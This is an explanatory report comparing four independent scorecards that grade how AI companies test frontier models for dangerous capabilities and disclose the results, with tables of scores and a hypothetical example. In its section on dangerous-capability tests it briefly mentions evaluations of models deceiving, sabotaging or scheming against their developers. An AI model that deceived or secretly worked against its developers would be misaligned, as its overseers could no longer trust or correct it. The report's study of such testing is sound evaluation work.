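# Independent scorecards of how AI companies test their models and report the results

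## What are the four scorecards, and what does each one grade?

Researchers and nonprofits publish AI safety scorecards, which compare how AI companies handle the risks of their products. Four of them cover, among other things, how companies test their most advanced models for danger and what they publish about those tests: Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. The companies they rate include the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

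Frontier developers mostly test their own models. They decide which dangers to look for, choose or write the tests, run them, and decide how much of the results to publish. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to this when he endorsed one of the scorecards in 2024, writing in a statement, "We can't let them grade their own homework" (quoted in Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

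Someone outside a company who wants to know how well it tested a model still depends mainly on what the company chose to publish, though this has begun to change. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

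### Reading a test report

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a company called Alder releases a new flagship model (the one model per company that a scorecard examines in a given edition). With it, Alder publishes a system card, also called a model card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. One page describes a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Alder asked the model 300 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses, and it answered 58% correctly. Alder also has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for, what results would trigger action and what that action is. The framework sets the trigger for this test at 70%, so Alder concludes that the model needs no extra safeguards. Alder adds that a security firm tried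 the model for five days before release and found nothing alarming.

A careful reader would first ask how hard Alder tried to get a score above 58%. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the tools, prompting, computing time or retraining that bring out the most a model can do in a test. If Alder tested the finished product, which it had trained to decline questions about weapons, many of the wrong answers may have been refusals, and someone who removed that training could get far more from the model. The score would instead overstate what the model can do if some of the 300 questions were in its training data, a problem known as train-test overlap.

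Alder does not explain where the 70% figure came from or what a trained virologist would score. A quiz is also weak evidence of whether a novice would get further in a laboratory with the model. A human uplift trial, which is a controlled study of how much better people perform a risky task with the model than without it, would test that directly.

The security firm's five days count as external testing, in which people outside the company test a model, usually before release. The reader would want to know who paid the firm, whether it could use the model without safeguards, and whether Alder could veto what the firm published. Even if the answers are good, nobody outside Alder has checked the virus test. That would take an independent review, in which outsiders check the company's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Evaluation transparency is how much outsiders can learn about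 which tests were run, how, by whom and with what results.

### The four projects

Stanford's index is the oldest of the four. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang brought together a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton to design it. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The first edition, in October 2023, used only public information to score ten companies on 100 indicators (an indicator is one item on which a scorecard collects evidence or awards points), ranging from training data and energy use to the model's effects on the economy. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition,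 which revised the indicators and scored 13 companies. The team gathered the information itself for companies that did not submit a report, such as Anthropic and xAI. Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index, in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. The index is meant to be annual, but the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists nothing newer than December 2025.

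AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the project unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organization. He listed actions that frontier developers could take to improve safety and evaluated some of the companies against the list. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one written from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. He also opened a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. Both sites appear dormant. The Future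 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates the last update of AI Lab Watch to September 15, 2025 and that of the companion site to September 1, 2025.

SaferAI is a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos. Chow reported that its main funders are the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and that it released its first ratings on October 2, 2024. They covered six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Campos presented them as a way to "fill a hole" until governments made such assessments themselves. For its July 2025 ratings, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI switched to percentages and graded only safety frameworks, using 65 criteria (its word for indicators). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies.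 The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped one of them, G42, write its framework. The latest update to the ratings that the Future of Life Institute records is from July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its first index in November 2024 and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts uses it to grade the companies. The latest edition covers nine companies. Besides public documents and press reports, the staff use a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They also borrow from two of the other projects. The domain on safety frameworks follows SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, and the record of companies' safety research builds on AI Lab Watch's tracker.

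The Future of Life Institute aims to publish two editions of its index a year. In early December 2026 the institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition, for which staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3. So neither this index nor Stanford's has had a new edition since July 2026, and neither covers tests that companies have reported since early June.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Evidence | Who scores | Scale | Latest edition |
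|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose about how they build, test and distribute a flagship model | Reports from companies; public documents where a company sends none | University researchers | 0 to 100 points | December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, written policies and disclosures, in six domains | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports, a company survey | Panel of seven outside experts | Letter grades, F to A+ | July 2026 |
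| SaferAI's ratings | Commitments in safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | 0 to 100% | Updated July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions that companies take, information they share and plans they make | Information that Stein-Perlman collects about each company | Stein-Perlman | 0 to 100% | Updated September 2025 |

### Disclosure, commitment and practice

Suppose Alder's safety framework includes a promise to run a human uplift trial before every major release. The promise is a commitment, running the trial is practice, and publishing the method and results is disclosure. Alder could run the trial without publishing anything about it, or promise it and never run it. In a real case, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

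The Stanford team grades disclosure. On the testing indicators, a company earns credit for what it makes available, such as its evaluation results, the code and prompts another group would need to repeat the evaluations, or the names of the outsiders who tested the model before release. Some of these points require the company to have done the work, since it can't publish a measurement of train-test overlap that it never made. But a company could test thoroughly in private and still score low.

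SaferAI grades commitments. Its 2024 ratings drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers, but its researchers later narrowed the scope to companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal, continuing commitment, while a system card may record something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (searching for a model's flaws without a fixed list of what to look for) in 2022. If its current framework does not include the practice, a grader cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it or dropped it after one experiment. Second, some companies publish far more than others, so the ratings could favor the largest. Third, system cards vary in detail even between models from one company, which makes consistent scoring hard. The researchers acknowledge that the narrower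 scope may lead them to underrate a company that works carefully but writes little, and to overrate one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly.

The other two projects mix practice, commitments and disclosure. In the AI Safety Index, the Risk Assessment domain covers testing and is supposed to grade practice; the Future of Life Institute specifies "implemented assessments, not stated commitments." But one of its six indicators measures how openly a company describes its elicitation methods rather than how good they are. The Safety Frameworks domain concerns commitments, and much of Information Sharing concerns disclosure. AI Lab Watch has a similar mix. One category covers sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities. Another covers planning, where Stein-Perlman (2025) wanted companies to prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and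 that safety proves difficult.

Practice is by far the hardest of the three to grade from outside. The Future of Life Institute has some evidence that does not come from the companies, including benchmark results from other organizations, investigative journalism and occasional whistleblower accounts. But for most questions about a company's internal tests, its panel relies on the company's own account. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims, has to assume official reports are truthful, and has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work. A bad grade for testing may therefore mean that a company did not run a test, or only that it did not report it.

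None of the four scorecards is devoted to evaluation transparency, so the relevant evidence comes from parts of each. In the Stanford index, nine of the 100 indicators deal directly with evaluations. They cover whether a company publishes its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards, whether outsiders could reproduce them, whether it reports train-test overlap, and which outside parties took part. The other 91 mostly concern topics such as data, computing power and usage policies, so a company's total score is a poor measure of its testing. The AI Safety Index covers testing in its six Risk Assessment indicators. Three are about internal testing (dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation and human uplift trials) and three are about outsiders (independent review, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which reward people for finding and reporting flaws). The survey adds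 questions about the outside evaluators' access and their ties to the company.

SaferAI's relevant criteria cover promises to measure risk against set thresholds, bring in outside auditors and report results. Frameworks commonly contain material of this kind; *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among their usual components. AI Lab Watch has a relevant category on sharing risk information, but its companion site is closer to the subject than anything else in the four projects. There Stein-Perlman examined the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations themselves. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he called the result "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals" that he knew of.

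## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index ask about evaluations, and how did companies score?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, with no partial credit. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern a model's inputs, such as training data and computing power. 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use, from usage policies to the customers it serves. All nine indicators on evaluations are among those about the model itself, and they contribute at most nine points to a company's total.

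### How the team scores a company

For each indicator, the Stanford-led team writes a question, notes on what would earn the point, and an invented example of a passing answer. In late April 2025, it contacted 23 companies and asked them to answer all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven did: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2025). Companies had four weeks to prepare their reports and could ask for two more weeks.

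The team compiled reports itself for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It used only material that the companies had published. As a cross-check, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same material. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. The researchers made all the scoring decisions. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined to take part and have no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

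Two researchers then scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Next, the team sent provisional scores to every company, including those that had not submitted a report, and gave them a week for a first reply. Many of the exchanges continued by email and video call. Companies clarified, corrected or added information on 19 indicators on average, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score depends considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process.

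All-or-nothing scoring led to some disputes. Anthropic publishes what kinds of input and output Claude 4 handles, but not the model's size or architecture. It argued that it should get the point for basic model properties, or that the team should split the indicator into parts, but the team gave it zero.

### The nine evaluation indicators

The table slightly shortens the wording of the indicators. "Safeguards" here means measures that a company builds into a model during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves.

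| Indicator | Question | Companies that met it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | Does the company test capabilities before release and publish the results at release? | 12 (all but Midjourney) |
| Reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Does it publish code and prompts with which outsiders can reproduce those results? | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Train-test overlap | Does it measure and publish the overlap between its training data and its capability tests? | 0 |
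| Risks evaluation | Does it test risks before release and publish the results at release? | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Reproducibility of risks evaluation | Does it publish code and prompts with which outsiders can reproduce those results? | 1 (IBM) |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Does it disclose which outside bodies evaluated the model before release? | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| External risk evaluation | Does it disclose the parties it contracted to evaluate risks? | 5 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
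| Mitigations efficacy | Does it test and publish the effect of its safeguards? | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Does it publish code and prompts with which outsiders can reproduce those results? | 0 |

Wan and colleagues do not report how many companies scored on pre-deployment risk evaluation, but their other figures imply that two did. The 13 companies earned 21 points across the five risk indicators, 19 of them on the other four. A company-by-company check shows that the two were IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses.

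Four of the nine indicators, the three on reproducibility and the one on train-test overlap, concern whether an outsider could check a company's results. The 13 companies could have earned 52 points in total on these four. IBM earned two, AI21 Labs earned one, and the other 11 earned none.

The overlap indicator requires a company to report a figure for every capability test whose results it publishes, and to explain how it calculated the figures. The team's invented example lists four tests with overlaps of 1.6% to 9%, found by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the tests. IBM, which met almost all the other indicators, said it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models but would do so for Granite 4.

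Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks. Their counts support this for capabilities, but only four companies earned the point for risk evaluations. Five others, including Google and Meta, listed the risks they had considered but did not earn the point for testing them. The researchers suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities because good results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

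A company can publish some results and still score zero for risks evaluation, because the point requires figures, at release, for most of the risks the company lists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It selected these reports because they were among the most detailed published that spring, and found that each contained useful details that the other two lacked. A single point for risks evaluation can't reflect such differences, and in the Stanford index OpenAI and Anthropic get the point while Google does not.

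The indicators don't distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations from other risk tests. Each company names its own risks, and results on discrimination or explicit content can count as much as results on biological weapons. None of the 100 indicators covers elicitation or human uplift trials.

### How IBM passed and Anthropic failed

To earn the index's point for reproducible risk evaluations, a company must release open-source code and prompts that would let someone else reproduce its results on all of its risk evaluations. These can differ from the code and prompts it used internally.

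IBM listed seven risks: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It tested for all seven with AttaQ, a set of prompts that IBM Research had already published, and reported scores from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is safer. For this indicator, IBM supplied a link to the prompts. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that the scorers found the prompts and a snippet of code there and awarded the point.

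Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 included a trial of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, several virology tests, sets of hacking challenges and tests of whether the model could do AI research. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes the company's answer on reproducibility, which was that some of its tests were public but it kept others private because publishing them could create safety risks and it did not want them to end up in training data. The team gave Anthropic zero for reproducibility because it had not released code and prompts for every risk evaluation.

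The scorers applied their rule correctly in both cases, but under that rule a company that can pass with one public test would lose the point by adding a confidential test of something more dangerous. Anthropic's second reason also shows a conflict between two of the indicators, because publishing test questions makes a result easier to reproduce but also makes the next model more likely to train on them. For data access, the scoring notes let a company withhold narrow parts of its data and still earn the point if it justifies doing so, but the notes on reproducing risk tests contain no such exception.

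The two companies' answers about capability tests were more similar. Both said they used public benchmarks. IBM added that anyone could rerun them with common evaluation software and named one such program. The scorers accepted this because the software includes the code and prompts. Anthropic named no software, and the scorers noted that it had added special instructions to the prompt for one benchmark without publishing its exact setup, so someone else running that benchmark might get a different score.

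Scores for outside testing before release show a similar pattern. Anthropic named many outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception and sabotage, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. It still scored zero because it had not disclosed the terms on which they worked. IBM disclosed that it pays two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, that it does not control their results, and that they report those results directly to IBM. It also disclosed that it can keep unfavorable results off two public leaderboards. These facts help readers judge how independent the testing is, and few companies provide them. But under the scoring notes, a company that says no outsider tested its model also gets this point.

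IBM's point for the efficacy of its safeguards is supported by even less evidence. Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclose such evaluations, but IBM said it had not measured risk before applying its safeguards. It explained that the unfinished model cannot follow instructions and so is unsuitable for the tests. The scorers accepted this explanation in place of a result.

### Overall scores

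Three companies scored well above the rest in 2025, and three scored below 20. The last column of the table shows each company's total for the nine evaluation indicators.

| Company | Flagship model in 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report | 2023 score | 2024 score | 2025 score | Evaluation indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | – | 64 | 95 | 7 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | – | 56 | 72 | 2 |
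| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 25 | 75 | 66 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 36 | 51 | 46 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 48 | 49 | 35 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | – | – | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | – | – | 26 | 1 |
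| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | – | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | – | – | 14 | 1 |

The average company scored 41 out of 100 overall but met only about a quarter of the evaluation indicators. Writer's overall score was more than double OpenAI's, but Writer met two evaluation indicators and OpenAI met four. Writer's lead came from indicators on other subjects. For example, it disclosed how much computing power its model required and what the model cost to build, and OpenAI disclosed neither. Anthropic and OpenAI met the same four evaluation indicators, so the 11-point gap between their overall scores comes entirely from other subjects.

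IBM's record shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about what a frontier developer could disclose, because IBM's models are small. IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B, the model whose risk results it reported, cost $10 million to build. IBM also had few test materials that would be dangerous to publish, because its list of risks has no separate entry for biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research.

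### How far did scores fall in 2025?

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But Wan and colleagues name several possible causes of the drop. The team had changed the indicators, the set of companies and part of how it gathered information, and most companies had new flagship models.

Most of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Stability AI left the index after 2024, when they averaged about 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

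| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Scores fell for seven of the nine companies in both editions and rose for the other two. The average and median changes were both losses of about six points, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 31 points for IBM to a loss of 37 for Mistral.

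The seven-company comparison matters because the method of reporting has a large effect on scores. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to compile the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Across the 2025 edition, company-written reports averaged 54 points and team-compiled reports averaged 25. A company can use its report to publish facts that no outside researcher could find, such as an organization chart.

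Part of that gap also reflects how open the companies are in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as a change log or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Companies that wrote reports met an average of 4.6 of the six, compared with 3.5 for the others.

The last row of the table shows little change only because IBM gained so much. Five of the seven companies lost points, and without IBM the average falls by seven points. The comparison also leaves out the two companies that stopped writing reports, and stopping is arguably a loss of transparency in itself. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, and 30% did in 2025. Anthropic, at least, still engaged extensively with the team after receiving its provisional scores. The reporting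 method is unlikely to explain all of Mistral's loss, because the company's flagship had changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

None of these averages corrects for the changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The team derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, because companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind and can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have gained or lost points.

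The nine unchanged indicators provide the clearest evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues give several such examples of real reductions in disclosure, but none concerns evaluations.

The evaluation scores can't show a trend because the team changed the indicators in 2025. It added one on train-test overlap and two on outside evaluators. It also specified that reproducibility requires open-source code and prompts, where earlier editions had been unclear.

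Six companies have appeared in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. The method changed between editions, and much of the 2024 rise came from new facts companies disclosed in their first reports. Among the six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

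### Does the index reward paperwork over openness?

Releasing a model's weights, which lets anyone download it, directly earns a company one point, the same as publishing a change log. A company that keeps its model closed can still score well by filling in the report. The company Writer scored 72 with its closed model Palmyra X5, while DeepSeek scored only 32 despite releasing the weights of DeepSeek-R1.

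For safety testing, that seems too little. Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own dangerous-capability evaluations on a downloaded model, and retrain it to remove its refusals, without the company's permission. Removing refusals is often necessary to bring out what a model can do. With a closed model, even a well-documented one, testers depend on whatever access the company grants.

Wan and colleagues distinguish openness, which they define as public access to at least the weights, from transparency, which they define as public access to information. The two often go together in their data. The five companies whose flagship models can be downloaded averaged 50 points in 2025, while the other eight averaged 35, and an open developer has had the top score in every edition. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release weights and disclose little else.

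Releasing a model openly is different from disclosing how it was evaluated. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 cannot learn from the model which tests DeepSeek ran before release or what it found. Outsiders still need documents about those tests to judge whether the company was careful.

The index does less to answer the complaint about paperwork. In 2025 the team provided example answers with its template for the first time, and almost every IBM answer copied their format. Several indicators also give credit for a clear statement that a company does not do something. There is a case for this, because a reader learns more from "no outsider tested this model" than from silence, but it means that points measure how completely a company answers. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* cites the score of 95 to support the claim in its title. The index supports the narrower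 claim that IBM disclosed more about its model than the other 12 companies did about theirs.

The researchers' ties to the industry, which they disclose at length, are another possible source of doubt. Besides Klyman's move to Google after the scores were final, Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, an AI company that the index does not score, and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. The two Stanford centers that house the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues state that these partnerships did not affect the method or the results. Readers can check much of the scoring, because the team publishes each company's answers and its own reasons for awarding or withholding every point.

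## What did the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index find about how companies test their models?

In its Risk Assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades elicitation and human uplift trials, which the Stanford index leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) received the highest grade in that domain, a C+, in the Summer 2026 edition. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

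### How the panel arrives at a grade

The institute's staff chose the nine companies partly by how their models ranked on April 11, 2026 on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but staff kept it for one more edition. Mistral was not in the previous edition.

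Staff then filled in a grading sheet for each of the 37 indicators, with an entry for every company. They had sent the company survey on April 20. Sixteen of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing, and six are about outside testing before release. The panel received the sheets on June 3, the day staff stopped collecting evidence.

Five of the seven reviewers are professors who work on AI or its risks: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain instead of scoring individual indicators, and decides how much each indicator should count. One reviewer could give outside testing most of the weight while another almost ignores it. Not every reviewer grades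 every domain.

The Future of Life Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages these into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes only excerpts from the reviewers' comments. Readers can therefore see the evidence and the final grade, but not how the panel got from one to the other.

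Each domain has its own grading scale to keep reviewers consistent. This is the Risk Assessment scale, slightly shortened. "Validity" means a test measures what it is meant to measure.

| Grade | Quality of the tests | Outside scrutiny | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state of the art; strong validity and reproducibility | Independent review | No potential for serious harm |
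| B | Robust; good validity and elicitation | Limited external review | Well controlled |
| C | Partial; uneven validity or elicitation | Little external input | Mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented; weak validity and elicitation | No external review | Poorly controlled |
| F | No credible assessment | – | Uncontrolled |

The last column concerns the model and its safeguards rather than the tests. Under a literal reading of the scale, a company that tested its model superbly and found it dangerous could not get an A. It is also unclear whether "external review" includes external testing or only a check of the company's own tests. If it includes only the check, every company in this edition would fall short of a B.

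### Which dangers do companies test for?

The first of the six indicators covers dangerous-capability evaluations. Staff looked mainly at system cards and sorted the tests they found into five kinds. Only five of the nine companies had published any.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
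| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception or sabotage by the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception only |
| Manipulating people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only as part of the deception tests |

The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are blank in all five rows. Z.ai published its model's score on a public benchmark for finding flaws in software, but staff did not count this as a risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of ability. Z.ai also told the institute that it had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details about those evaluations.

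Several of the companies that did test found that their models were close to or past the thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in both biological and cyber capability, one level below "Critical". Meta found that Muse Spark reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added, and judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the lower of its two thresholds for such weapons, so it applied the stronger protections that threshold requires. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign it a risk level, so readers can't tell how the scores affected its decision to release the model.

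On two of its tests of laboratory knowledge, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with groups of 19 and 12 scientists with PhDs. Alder's virus quiz had no human score for comparison.

Some of the most consequential conclusions depend more on judgment than on tests. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. One reason was that it had seen no sustained doubling in the speed at which its models' capabilities were improving. The other was the opinion of its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Outsiders have no way to reproduce those impressions. Anthropic also ran the model on research tasks, which outsiders could in principle rerun, but according to the grading sheet it used the results only as context.

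One reason for relying on judgment is that the tests have become too easy. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models solve nearly all the standard hacking challenges, and OpenAI reported the same for its professional-level set. Once a model gets almost everything right, the test can no longer show whether its successor is more dangerous. OpenAI added an open-ended test in which GPT-5.5 looked for ways to attack widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI said it rated the model below "Critical" because it did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

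The panel had mixed views of this evidence. Two reviewers said OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and for scheming (a model secretly working against its developer). Another complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" across the industry and of companies that never explain how they choose which risks to test. The praise for OpenAI is a little surprising because its entry for manipulation is blank. In its summary, the institute criticizes Meta for the same gap but does not mention OpenAI's.

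The sheets also record whether each company released the version it had tested. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did, according to the sheets. Google DeepMind made further changes after its final tests and, according to its entry, described all of them in the model's documentation. But in its survey answer, the company said that the changes were very minor and that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. It referred instead to its fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro, the last model it considers a new flagship. The published survey table appears to repeat this answer in OpenAI's column by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is unclear.

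### How hard did they push the models?

The elicitation indicator grades how well a company describes its methods. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent attempt. A company that counts single attempts will report 10%. If it counts the challenge as solved when any of 12 attempts succeeds, it will report 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, for the same model, and with 30 attempts it will report about 96%. In the sheets, OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 12 attempts at its hacking challenges, Meta reported results for anything from one attempt to 30, and Anthropic gave a single-attempt rate measured over ten trials. Readers need these details to compare the scores.

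Companies also differ in how they handle refusals when testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all reported using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have some or all of the refusal training removed. The Future of Life Institute credits the leading companies in general with this practice, but its entry on Google DeepMind's elicitation does not include it. That entry lists tools, repeated prompting and Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini more computing time to reason. Most of the entry's detail comes from the report on Gemini 3 Pro rather than the report on the model the panel was grading.

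Giving a model more computing time does not always improve its performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on the cyber tests with Deep Think on than with it off, so a company that tested it only with Deep Think on would have underestimated its abilities.

None of the entries mentions retraining a model to make it better at a dangerous task, rather than more willing to do it. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary guidelines for complying with the EU AI Act, lists fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as one way to bring out a model's full ability in a test. The omission is important when a model's weights could leak or the company plans to release them, because anyone who obtained the weights could do the retraining.

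xAI's entry has a single line, about versions with the safeguards removed, and the panel called its elicitation weak. The other four companies reported nothing.

### Two blank rows

The institute wants companies to run human uplift trials with realistic tasks, some participants with relevant expertise, and a model without safety filters, and to publish the methods and findings. No company in this edition of the index reported such a trial for its flagship model. One reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector."

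Some earlier models had been tested in uplift trials. Anthropic ran two with Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of the model the panel graded. In one, experts with PhDs had to work out a difficult virology procedure. A laboratory called Panoplia ran a randomized trial to test whether novices did better at practical biology work with several AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of its cost. For OpenAI, staff found no mention of a randomized uplift trial since the GPT-5 system card.

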